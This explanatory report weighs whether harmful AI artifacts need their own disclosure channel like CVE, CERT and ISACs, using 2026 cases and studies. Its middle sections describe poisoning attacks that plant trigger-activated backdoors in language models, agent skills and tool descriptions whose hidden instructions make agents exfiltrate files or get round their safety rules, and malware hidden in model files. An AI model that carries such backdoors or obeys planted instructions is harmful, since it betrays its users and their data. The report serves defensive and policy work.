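# A Disclosure Channel for Harmful AI Artifacts: Whether AI Needs Its Own CVE, CERT and ISAC

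## How software flaws are named, coordinated and shared

A disclosure channel is a standing arrangement that lets people who find something dangerous in a technical product warn those able to act. Ordinary software has had one for decades. Finders report a flaw to whoever maintains the software, the flaw gets a public number, and security teams use that number to check whether their systems are affected. No organisation does all of this for harmful AI artifacts. These are files or packages, such as trained models, datasets or instructions for AI agents, that shape what an AI system does and work against the people who use them. Whether AI needs its own channel depends largely on what the existing one does and which organisation does each part.

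A software flaw's public number is called a CVE ID, after the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures program. Other organisations add detail and a severity score, bring together the people who must fix the flaw, and share warnings confidentially. People often say "CVE" when they mean this whole system.

### One flaw, from report to patch

Around the start of November 2026, a serious flaw became public in OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to a large share of the world's servers. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explained that the flaw affected only systems that use OpenSSH with musl (a compact version of the standard C library) and without PAM, the component that usually checks passwords on Linux. On those systems, OpenSSH accepted any long enough password for accounts that should have rejected every password. Özgün Kültekin had reported the flaw to the OpenSSH maintainers,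 who credited him in the release notes for a new version, 10.6p2.

At first the flaw had only a nickname, "sshole". By the following week it had an ID, CVE-2026-123158, and attackers were already exploiting the flaw. GreyNoise, which runs decoy servers to watch attacks, saw one group break in and install a backdoor. On 9 November the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have used, and gave federal agencies three days to patch it.

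Most administrators did not need to do anything. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont pointed out that in practice only machines running Alpine Linux were exposed, not those running Debian, Ubuntu or Red Hat. The owner of an Alpine server could use the ID to find the fix, which was to replace the installed version of OpenSSH with the new one.

### Naming

MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, manages the CVE Program, and CISA oversees it (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). CISA is also the program's only sponsor. The program requires reasonable evidence of a flaw that is public or soon will be. It then issues a CVE ID and a CVE Record, a short public entry describing the flaw. Makers of scanning tools, software suppliers and security teams rely on the ID to be sure they are talking about the same flaw.

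The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) define a vulnerability roughly as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit, harming confidentiality, integrity or availability. An attacker might read data, change it, or stop a service from working. The definition excludes general-purpose malicious code.

CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) are organisations that the program authorises to assign IDs within a published scope. There were 502 at the end of March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026), and more than 530 by August, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Many are suppliers that cover their own products. Others are open-source foundations, national response teams, firms that run bug bounties (payments for reported flaws) and research groups.

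Anyone who wants an ID must first approach the CNA whose scope fits best, which is often the product's supplier. The CVE Program calls this the right of first refusal. If the flaw is already public and the supplier declines to assign an ID or doesn't answer within 72 hours, the decision moves to a Root, an organisation that supervises a group of CNAs. If the Root judges that the vulnerability is real, it must direct another CNA, or a "CNA of last resort", to assign the ID within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. On paper, a public flaw should therefore have an ID within about six days. The process lets those who know the product best decide first, though they may also have the most to lose from admitting the flaw. The time limits stop them from blocking an ID by staying silent.

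No such deadline applies to a flaw that is still secret, and a finder whose request for an ID fails has to go through dispute resolution. The limits also don't reflect everyday experience, since an ID can arrive almost at once or take months, depending on who assigns it (O'Flaherty, 2026, *CISA's CVE program shake-up*).

### Detail and severity

A CVE Record can contain little detail. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes in every CVE Record, and its analysts "enrich" records by adding severity scores and lists of affected products in a standard format. Scanning tools compare those lists with what an organisation has installed, and security teams use the results to decide what to patch first.

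The scores follow the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a scale from 0 to 10 maintained by the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association. An analyst answers set questions, including whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether the attack needs an existing login or a victim who clicks on something, and how badly confidentiality, integrity and availability would suffer. A formula turns the answers into a number. The OpenSSH flaw would score higher both because an attacker can reach it remotely and because the attack needs no valid password.

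The basic score reflects how bad a flaw could be, but attackers exploit very few flaws. Hackaday cited a count of about 200 entries in CISA's exploited catalogue out of roughly 95,000 CVE IDs assigned in 2026. VulnCheck, a security company with a broader catalogue, puts the exploited share at around 1.4%. The two catalogues evidently count different things, but by either count, a team that patched strictly by score would spend most of its time on flaws that nobody is attacking.

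### Coordination

The usual way to get a flaw fixed is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells the party able to fix it, and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. During the delay, called the embargo, those who know of the flaw keep it to themselves. The CVE Program lists these practices among the common elements of disclosure policies but requires no particular policy, and some CNAs take no part in disclosure.

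Often the finder and the supplier can handle a flaw themselves. A coordinator becomes useful when the supplier does not reply, or when many companies' products contain the same faulty code and none of them should publish before the others are ready. The oldest such body is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, founded in 1988 after a self-spreading program, the Morris worm, disabled a sizeable part of the early internet. Finders submit reports through its web platform, VINCE. CERT/CC staff open a case and invite the affected suppliers into a shared space to discuss the flaw and state whether their products have it. CERT/CC then publishes a public note. Its long-standing policy is to publish 45 days after the first report whether or not a patch exists, which gives slow suppliers a reason to act sooner.

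Governments also coordinate the disclosure of software flaws. CISA has a branch for this work, and its chief, Lindsey Cerkovnik, told a conference in August that her team was handling between 360 and 400 cases at a time, clearly more than it had a year earlier, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

### Sharing in confidence

Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs) let defenders share information that does not belong in a public record. For example, a hospital that has found an intruder may want to warn other hospitals without alerting the intruder or telling its patients and insurer. ISACs are membership bodies, usually one per sector, that grew out of a 1998 US presidential directive on protecting critical infrastructure. Members report attacks and submit indicators, which are facts that help defenders recognise a threat. The centre's staff sort and compare these submissions, then send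 alerts for members' security teams to act on. In the OpenSSH case, the security firm Previdian saw attempts from thirteen internet addresses. A list of those addresses is a typical indicator, and it is useful even to an organisation that cannot patch immediately.

This kind of sharing depends on recipients knowing who else they may share a message with. The Traffic Light Protocol, which FIRST also maintains, is a set of labels that tells them. RED restricts the information to the people addressed. AMBER allows them to pass it on within their own organisation and to clients who need to know, and a stricter form of AMBER excludes clients. GREEN allows sharing within the wider professional community, and CLEAR allows sharing with anyone. Health-ISAC's bulletin *H-ISAC TLP White Hacking Healthcare August 13, 2026* (2026) is labelled WHITE, the older name for CLEAR, so the American Hospital Association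 was free to put it on a public website. The labels are not legally binding by themselves, but someone who ignores them risks being sent less information in future.

### The strain of 2026

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's count of CVEs published in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. According to Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026), FIRST's median forecast in February was about 59,000 for the year, though it considered 100,000 possible. In September, when the total was a little over 67,000, a projection quoted in SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026) put the year's total at about 96,000. Since then, the count has risen by an average of more than 500 a day, roughly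 three times the rate in the first months of the year.

Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people searching for flaws with AI tools. This is his judgement from handling the reports, not a measurement, but few in the field seem to dispute that AI tools are contributing. The flaws he is describing are ordinary software bugs that AI systems helped to find. The CVE totals don't show how many AI models have backdoors trained into them, which is a separate problem.

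The NVD was the first part of the system to fall behind. NIST (2026) reported that CVE submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that its analysts enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, without catching up. Since 15 April 2026 they have routinely enriched only records that meet set priority criteria. The rest still appear in the database, labelled "Lowest Priority - not scheduled for immediate enrichment", and users can ask for an exception by email. NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score where the CNA has supplied one, and it moved the backlog from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category, from which it may enrich records as resources allow. An ID therefore no longer implies that a neutral analyst has looked at the flaw. In August NIST asked the public whether current identifiers, product naming schemes and severity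 scores are still sufficient, with comments due by 13 October, according to ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026).

On 30 July the CVE Program held a four-hour online forum on AI and vulnerability discovery, for which more than 700 people from 70 countries registered. According to the forum notes (CVE Program, 2026), some participants reported receiving at least ten times as many reports as before. Many of those reports were duplicates or false alarms, and some cited files and functions that do not exist in the software. Several participants said that obviously bad reports were becoming rarer, but that this had not made their work easier because wrong reports now tend to look as professional as correct ones. Daniel Larson of CISA said that, for the CNAs of last resort, AI tools are finding flaws in abandoned projects that nobody is clearly responsible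 for, and that when a supplier does exist, it may be too busy to confirm the finding in time.

The forum drew heavily on people who receive reports (about half said they handle intake and validation), and its hosts treated the polling as a trial run. Its answers are therefore better evidence of which parts of the work are difficult than of how much the work has grown. A minority had noticed no meaningful change, while others said AI already saved them time in drafting records and reproducing flaws. Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security objected to the talk of catastrophe, arguing that CVE is a naming system and a longer list of names is not in itself a greater danger. He has a point about risk, but volunteers still have to read the extra reports. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer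 tool curl, closed the project's bug bounty in January because AI-generated reports were swamping his team.

The program has begun to adjust. It has given OpenAI and Anthropic temporary CNA status so they can assign IDs to certain flaws their models find. Some CNAs had been describing several flaws under one ID, and the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 2 September record a plan to make one flaw per ID an explicit requirement. Later that month, CISA published a framework for a "Quality Era" without targets or deadlines, according to Mascellino's *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (2026). Insiders disagree about whether these changes will be enough. Cerkovnik said in August that the program would find a way to scale, but Katie Noble, a CVE Board member, told another audience the same week that she did not think it could keep up.

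### What the system takes for granted

Money and better tools might ease the problem of volume. The system also depends on assumptions about the flaws it handles, and the OpenSSH case went as well as it did because those assumptions held.

An administrator can check which version of OpenSSH a machine runs and compare it with a list of affected versions. Even for ordinary software, this comparison often works poorly. At the July forum, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat complained that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers force people to check by hand.

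OpenSSH also has maintainers who could write a fix. An embargo makes sense only if somebody uses the time to write one. By contrast, Clubic reported that VulnCheck published 14 flaws in the XWEB EVO, a supermarket refrigeration controller whose manufacturer had issued no patches since March. The first attempted attack on VulnCheck's decoys came an hour and forty minutes after the flaws appeared in the NVD. Owners could do little except take the device off the internet and plan to replace it.

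Kültekin's claim was also easy to test by typing a long password and seeing whether the server granted access. A maintainer who can reproduce a flaw does not have to trust the person who reported it, which is why speakers at the forum kept asking for working demonstrations instead of long descriptions.

People generally expect a patch to resolve a software flaw, and the CVE Program's counting rules reflect this. Two flaws are counted separately if a supplier could fix one without fixing the other, and products that share the same faulty code share one ID. An update does resolve most flaws on most machines, but there are exceptions. For example, updating OpenSSH does not remove an intruder who has already installed a backdoor.

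Unlike OpenSSH, a trained model may have no version number. Hundreds of people may have made altered copies of it, and its publisher may be the attacker. The harmful behaviour may be hidden among billions of learned numbers and appear only when the input contains a certain phrase, so a reviewer who does not know the phrase sees nothing wrong. Other artifacts raise different problems. Withdrawing a poisoned dataset does not repair models already trained on it, and a malicious skill for an AI agent can be a page of plain English. A disclosure channel for such artifacts has to settle who names them, who checks the claims about them, and what people who have already downloaded them can do.

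## What an AI artifact is and how one can be harmful

An AI artifact is a file or package that passes between parties and affects what an AI system does. The most familiar example is a set of model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Other examples are adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust a larger model), datasets, prompt templates, tool servers and agent skills. An agent skill is a package of instructions, and sometimes code, that an AI agent loads to do a task. People download models and datasets from hubs such as Hugging Face, where anyone can publish them, and skills from similar registries.

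An artifact is harmful if it acts against the interests of those who use it, whether through malicious code, learned behaviour or hidden instructions. A model that helps its user write phishing emails is not harmful in this sense, even if the emails harm other people, because it does what its user wants. A model that is merely inaccurate doesn't qualify either.

### What the definition leaves out

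The software that loads an artifact is separate from the artifact itself. *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, a 2024 post by the software security company JFrog, mentions CVE-2023-6730, a flaw in Hugging Face's transformers library. Because of the flaw, loading an innocent-looking model could run code from a second, malicious one. Updating the library removes the flaw but leaves the malicious model on the hub, while deleting the model leaves the flaw in every copy of the library that nobody has updated.

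A hosted service is also distinct from the artifacts used to build it. A company may build a chatbot from a downloaded model, a few skills and its own code, and its customers use only the finished chatbot. An incident is an event in which someone comes to harm, such as the theft of passwords from a laptop. A harmful artifact can stay on a hub for months without causing an incident, and many incidents involve no harmful artifact.

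These distinctions matter because different causes can do the same damage. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) sorts compromised agents by whether the malicious part is in the weights, the agent's stored memory, a skill or tool, a package's code, or a message the agent reads. He also includes cases where the company hosting the service is itself collecting data. Matsuoka points out that any of these can end in the same loss of files, but each calls for different evidence and a different remedy. A malicious email that an agent reads while sorting an inbox is not an AI artifact, because nobody adopted it as part of the system.

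A model that people can use only through a company's website or programming interface is harder to classify. The model never leaves the company, so it is a service that only the company can inspect or repair. The material that went into it may still be an artifact, such as a set of training examples bought from a contractor.

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that an operator gives a model before the user's first message. A prompt that a company writes for its own product and keeps private is part of that product's configuration. It becomes an artifact when someone publishes it for others to reuse or packs it into a model file. Many model files already contain something similar, a chat template, which specifies how to combine instructions and messages into the text the model receives.

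A tool server is a program that connects an AI system to data or lets it take actions such as sending a message. Most now follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that appeared in late 2024. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), in *Security and Safety in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, explain that such a server can run on the user's own machine or remotely. A server that the user downloads and runs is clearly an artifact. If the server is remote, the user's system receives only a description of each tool, not the program itself, and the model reads that description to decide when to use the tool. It makes sense to treat the descriptions as artifacts and the remote server as a service, though the operator can rewrite a description after users have approved the tool.

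Not everything harmful on a model hub is an AI artifact. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes 3,501 pages that JFrog found on Hugging Face in late November 2026. They advertised tools for the game Roblox and led visitors to malware that steals passwords. In January, according to TechRadar's *Hugging Face platform hijacked to send out Android malware*, attackers had used the hub to store malicious phone software. Hugging Face had to deal with both, but neither the pages nor the phone software affected what any AI system does.

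### Code that runs when a file is loaded

Many developers save models with pickle, a part of the Python programming language that turns objects in a program's memory into a file. The file holds instructions for rebuilding those objects, which Python carries out when someone loads it. An instruction can call a function, so an attacker can include a command that runs when the victim loads the file, even if they never use the model. Hugging Face developed an alternative format, safetensors, to avoid this, but the security company ReversingLabs notes that pickle remains very popular. JFrog (2025) lists other formats that can run code on loading, and some that can run it while the model is answering, including GGUF, a common format for running language models at home.

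Researchers have found such files in the wild. By early 2024, JFrog's scans of Hugging Face had found about 100 models with what it considered real harmful payloads. One of them, from a new user called baller423, opened a connection that gave a distant server control of the victim's computer. The intent behind it is unclear. The server's address belonged to a South Korean research network, and a near-identical model from an apparently related account carried a notice not to download it. JFrog connected a decoy computer to the server for a day, but no commands arrived. It suspected that researchers had uploaded the model. JFrog says that most of the supposedly malicious payloads on the hub come from researchers or bug hunters proving that they can run code, often by doing something as harmless as opening the calculator. However, it took users' complaints about another of these models as a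 sign that the model had harmed people, and Hugging Face blocked that one.

In February 2025 ReversingLabs reported two more models containing code that would give an attacker control of a user's computer. Hugging Face's security scan had not flagged either one. They too looked like tests of a technique, and neither imitated a popular model. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours of the report and changed its scanner.

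The hub's scanning also raises false alarms. JFrog examined the models that Hugging Face marked "unsafe" because of their pickle files, and judged more than 96% of the warnings to be false. JFrog published that figure while launching a competing scanner on the same hub, so it had an incentive to find fault with the existing one. Even a much lower rate would be a problem, because in 2024 the hub marked suspicious pickle files but still let people download them, so the warnings protected only people who believed them.

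### Behaviour learned from poisoned data

A model can also be harmful without containing any malicious code. Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, which an attacker can add to. In data poisoning, the attacker places chosen examples in the training data to teach the model something. If those examples pair a rare phrase with an unwanted behaviour, the model may learn to produce the behaviour whenever the phrase appears and to act normally otherwise. This is called a learned backdoor, and the phrase is its trigger.

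Earlier research assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would be an impractical amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a model). Half of the models received about 20 tokens (word fragments) of training text per parameter, a common ratio of data to model size. The other half, all from the two smallest sizes, received half or double that amount.

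The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document opened with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The team wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and sensible text otherwise. To measure success, they compared the perplexity of a model's output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, with and without the trigger. The team took a rise of more than 50 to mean that the text was visibly damaged.

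The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 13-billion-parameter model needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest one, even though it was trained on over 20 times as much clean text. The 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the larger model's 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%.

Smaller experiments gave similar results. The team resumed training an existing open model to make it switch from English to German at a trigger, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. They also tested fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed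 the same pattern when the team fine-tuned it through OpenAI's public interface.

Souly and colleagues showed in a laboratory that a backdoor can be planted with few examples, but they say plainly that they did not demonstrate a complete attack. They did not check whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant, so the study leaves open whether it would reach the public. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor. Producing gibberish is also simple to learn, and a backdoor that makes an agent steal files in particular circumstances might take many more examples.

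The closest thing to a reported case outside the laboratory is a claim about DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released in 2025. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used for training, and that users could then get past the model's safety rules. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote, so the claim comes from the person who says they did it. Outsiders would also find it hard to prove, because a model that breaks its safety rules in response to a certain phrase may have learned to do so from planted text, or its rules may have been easy to get past anyway.

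The malicious models that JFrog and ReversingLabs describe carried code, and none is confirmed to have a learned backdoor. Matsuoka analyses a much more elaborate attack, in which a dormant instruction reaches many agents and a later message sets off destruction across all of them. He found no public case of this attack in evidence up to 5 August 2026, but that is little evidence about whether a single backdoored model is already in circulation. The lack of a confirmed case is weak reassurance, because a tester who does not know the trigger may see nothing wrong.

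### Genuine models, altered and republished

An attacker can download a well-regarded model, change it and publish the result as a convenient version, all without access to anyone's training data. Users are used to getting models this way because many of the models on hubs are derivatives, made from other models by fine-tuning, merging, compression or format conversion. Matsuoka lists people who fine-tune, merge or compress models among those who could introduce a backdoor. The original developer may have done nothing wrong and may never hear of the altered version.

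The Llama experiment is good laboratory evidence that the alteration itself works, since Souly and colleagues started from a model that Meta had already released. Weights can also hide malware. TrendAI's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* describes EvilModel, a 2021 demonstration that stored malware in the least significant digits of a model's weights with almost no effect on the model's performance. The malware does nothing until another program extracts and runs it.

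There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. TrendAI lists a 2023 case in which backdoored models spread through insecure cloud registries, but its entry names no model or victim. The best-documented recent case did not involve altered weights. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes how a security specialist named Düzgün searched 3.27 million public Hugging Face repositories and found five malicious ones with 2,428 downloads between them.

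In the campaign that Düzgün studied most closely, the attackers added a Windows program to the end of a GGUF model file, after the weights, where the software that runs models does not read. They also added a hidden instruction to the chat template to begin every answer with a command. Running that command extracted and started the program, which could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and take pictures with the webcam. Otherwise, the model worked normally.

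Accounts differ on how the malware started. The iXBT report says that chatting with the model infects nobody and that users had to run the command themselves. HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, a Japanese summary, says the malware ran once an application loaded the new template. The iXBT account is more detailed and fits better with what a template normally does, which is to arrange text. According to the Japanese summary, the first model appeared on 14 November and another two days later, both already containing the malware but with no means of starting it. The attackers changed the templates on 26 November, so someone who examined them in the first week would have found nothing wrong.

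Skills provide a clear case of someone altering a genuine artifact and republishing it. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found an almost word-for-word copy of a legitimate presentation skill. The copy had three extra lines (487 instead of 484), which led the agent to run a "backup" script that sent the user's files to an outside server.

### Trusted names

Imitating a name takes less work than altering a model. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. Within weeks a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter appeared on Hugging Face with a nearly identical description. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the repository's instructions told users to run a setup script. On Windows, the script downloaded malware that collected browser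 data and cryptocurrency wallets. The script got its next command from an outside web page, so the attackers could swap the malware without changing the repository.

The security company HiddenLayer identified the repository as malicious on 7 May. By then it was first on the hub's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thought these figures were "almost certainly artificially inflated", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*. They are better evidence of how easily an attacker can make a repository look popular than of how many people ran the script. Hugging Face disabled the repository, and further analysis found six more with a similar script. Several of them borrowed the names of well-known models such as Qwen and DeepSeek.

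A hijacked account would be harder to spot because the account name would be genuine. TrendAI notes that in 2023 the security company Wiz found exposed access tokens and weak isolation on Hugging Face's platform, which might have let an outsider tamper with other people's models. JFrog, ReversingLabs and HiddenLayer do not describe a hijacked account in any of their cases.

### Instructions that redirect an agent

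A skill can do harm through instructions written in plain English. When an agent loads a skill, it adds the skill's instruction file to the text the model works from, which also includes the user's request. The agent tends to follow these instructions, and it usually has the same access to files and accounts as the user. Liu and colleagues examined an email skill with an instruction to send an attacker's address a copy of every message that had several recipients, without asking permission or mentioning it. An agent may follow this instruction even though it would make a person suspicious.

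Liu and colleagues did the most thorough study of how common such skills are. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from two community registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. Automated checks, partly by a language model, flagged 4,287 as suspicious. The team ran each of these for up to 60 seconds in an isolated environment stocked with fake passwords, and watched what it read and sent out. Two of the researchers independently reviewed the 762 whose behavior called for a closer look, and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the original collection. Most of the other 605 were harmless, and many were legitimate security tools.

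One publisher made 85 of the 157 (54.1%). Its skills came from one template and imitated 85 different brands, each with the same assurances that the user's passwords were safe. The study's percentages therefore partly reflect one attacker's habits. The total is also a lower bound. When the team rechecked a sample of 413 suspicious skills that it had not confirmed, 93.2% had dormant triggers that its tests had not set off, though a dormant trigger need not be malicious. The snapshot is also out of date, since a later check in 2026 found 12.6 times as many skills.

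The registries eventually removed or delisted all 157, which Liu and colleagues treat as independent confirmation of their findings. This is fairly weak confirmation, because a registry has little reason to keep a free skill after receiving a detailed warning about it.

Most of these skills were not designed to take control of the agent. In 110 of them, the main technique was to download and run outside code, with no attempt to override the agent's safety rules, while 24 did include such an attempt. Yet 84.2% of the harmful elements the team counted were in the instruction files, and only 8.5% were in code. The attackers mostly wanted passwords and data, as with ordinary malware, but they delivered the attack in text that an agent would act on. *MalSkillBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in 703 malicious skills from another registry, ClawHub, where 86.3% of the skills demanded that the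 user or agent first install a fake prerequisite.

Other counts differ widely. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a report by the technology company Cisco that one campaign had planted over 800 malicious skills on ClawHub by March, roughly 20% of the registry. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed only 76 there by hand, counting republished copies separately and leaving many suspicious skills unreviewed. *MalSkills* (2026) confirmed 400 across seven registries, including 262 previously unreported ones from three registries that claim to check for security problems. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) confirmed 131, including 82 disguised with an innocent cover story. The totals can't be added together because the studies used different methods on registries that change from week to week, and they probably found some of the same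 skills. Still, five separate teams confirmed malicious skills in public registries, which makes these skills the best-documented kind of harmful artifact in the wild.

Tool descriptions can carry the same sort of instruction. Gaire and colleagues describe an attacker who writes an order into the description of an apparently useful tool. The model reads the description and may act on the order, even though the user approved only the tool's stated purpose. An operator can also offer a harmless tool, wait for people to install it and then change it. It is unclear how often attackers use these methods, because Gaire and colleagues drew on published security analyses and did not scan live servers, and Liu and colleagues left tool servers out of their collection.

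## Whether a harmful artifact counts as a vulnerability

The CVE Program gives IDs only to vulnerabilities. A backdoored model or a malicious skill can therefore get an ID only if a CNA, one of the organisations that assign them, agrees that it is a vulnerability. The program's rules settle some cases and leave others to the CNA's judgement. The chipmaker NVIDIA and the security company Palo Alto Networks disagree about whether CVE should extend to AI models.

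### How the CVE rules treat malice

The CVE Program's current rules (version 4.2.0, in effect since 25 August 2026) define a vulnerability in two parts joined by a semicolon. The first is an exploitable weakness in a product, and the second is a set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate an "explicit or implicit security policy". It isn't clear whether the second part is an alternative to the first or only restates it. The difference matters for AI because a model trained to leak files when triggered may have no weakness in the usual sense of a mistake its maker would want to correct, yet its behaviour violates a policy almost any user would take for granted.

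Both parts apply to AI as much as to other software. Rule 4.2.3 bars a CNA from basing its decision solely on the type of technology, and lists artificial intelligence and machine learning as examples. So a CNA can't refuse an ID just because the affected file contains weights instead of code.

Two rules deal with malice directly. Under rule 4.1.7, "general purpose deliberately malicious code" must not count as a vulnerability. Under rule 4.1.8, a product that someone has modified to become malicious may count, and the examples are trojan horses, backdoors and similar supply chain compromises. (Older discussions call these rules 4.1.8 and 4.1.9, because the August revision renumbered them without changing the wording.) The program treats "must not" as binding, but "may" leaves the choice to the CNA, so two CNAs could reach opposite decisions about the same altered model without breaking the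 rules.

The program does not explain why it treats the two differently, but examples from ordinary software suggest a reason. Ransomware is malicious from the start, has no supplier who will fix it, and already gets names from antivirus companies. When an attacker slips a backdoor into a program that people rely on, its users need to know which versions are affected, and a CVE Record can list those versions. In 2024, a backdoor in xz, a compression tool found on many Linux systems, received the ID CVE-2024-3094. It affected versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, so administrators could go back to an earlier one.

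Under the rules, a CNA should also assign an ID whether or not a fix exists. If it can't reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort, it should still assign one so that people can refer to the issue. The "independently fixable" test (rule 4.1.9, formerly 4.1.10) only helps a CNA count flaws, not decide whether something malicious is a flaw.

A CNA must not assign IDs to vulnerabilities that someone planted deliberately for education or research. The program's example is WebGoat, a practice application that is insecure on purpose. This rule could be hard to apply on a model hub, because whether a model qualifies for an ID could depend on why its uploader planted the payload. Nobody has established why the uploader of the baller423 model did so.

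### NVIDIA's argument for keeping models out

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the case against giving CVE IDs to models. NVIDIA publishes models and so has an interest in the answer, but its argument is worth considering on its merits.

NVIDIA argues that the exploitable mistakes, such as poor handling of user sessions or an unsafe file format, are in the software that loads and runs a model. The model's weights are a static file of numbers that does nothing on its own. NVIDIA compares this to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker extracts the contents of a database one bit at a time through a badly written application. The database answers queries as designed, so the fault lies with the application that passed on the attacker's queries unchecked.

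NVIDIA then argues that most attacks on models work against models in general. With enough access, an attacker can copy a model's behaviour by querying it many times. They can also test whether a particular person's record was in the training data, or change an image slightly so that a classifier mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign. Assigning a CVE ID to one model would only restate that models are open to these attacks.

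NVIDIA thinks a vulnerability ID should help people act on a problem. It proposes asking whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the issue is specific enough to one model that an ID would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both questions is almost always no.

NVIDIA makes one exception, for model weights that an attacker has backdoored by poisoning the training data. If others can reproduce the backdoor, the weights are a distinct, trackable object and may deserve a CVE ID. Even then, NVIDIA thinks checking where data and models came from will often work better.

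### How well the argument holds up

NVIDIA is right that many reported AI flaws are in the surrounding software. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* includes the record for CVE-2026-78379, a flaw in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools. A specially written prompt could bypass the human approval step and run code on the computer hosting the agent. The remedy was to upgrade the tools to version 0.8.5, without retraining a model. In the same month, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), Microsoft assigned CVE-2026-24301 to a chain of flaws in its Copilot assistant that could leak data through connected services and corrupt the assistant's stored memory. Microsoft patched the flaws on its own servers.

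The comparison with SQL injection works less well when someone has trained a model to misbehave. A carefully written application can still leak files if it relies on a backdoored model, because its developer can't filter out an unknown trigger. The developer can limit the damage by restricting which files the model can reach, but the same is true of any compromised program, and nobody withholds CVE IDs from programs for that reason. Model weights can also qualify even though they are static, because a compiled program is likewise a file that does nothing until a computer runs it, and CVE IDs routinely cover compiled programs.

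NVIDIA's account also leaves a gap when a model file contains ordinary malicious code. NVIDIA says any CVE ID belongs to the framework that loads the file, which is true if the framework has a bug. But the pickle format executes instructions by design, and Python's documentation warns people not to load pickle files they don't trust. A framework that loads a malicious pickle file in the documented way may have nothing to fix, and the file itself falls under the ban on malicious code, so quite possibly neither gets an ID. NVIDIA recommends converting models to a safer format, which protects people in future but doesn't warn those who have already loaded the file.

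The point that attacks apply to all models is a good reason not to give every model an ID for every known attack. However, the CVE rules do not exclude a flaw for being widespread. If there is no secure way to use some function or specification of a product, a CNA must assign a single ID for it. The program also accepts that changes over time can create vulnerabilities, and cites CVE-2004-2761, which concerns the MD5 algorithm once common in digital certificates. That ID was useful because people could switch to a different algorithm. No known language model is safe from every jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules), so users have no similar alternative. NVIDIA's conclusion about jailbreaks therefore seems right, but because an ID would not help anyone choose a safer model, not because jailbreaks are widespread.

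NVIDIA's requirement that a CVE ID be useful is stricter than the CVE rules, under which even flaws in abandoned products qualify. A backdoored model would still meet it. Someone who learns that a particular weight file has a backdoor can't patch the weights, but they can delete the file, return to an earlier version and look for other models made from it.

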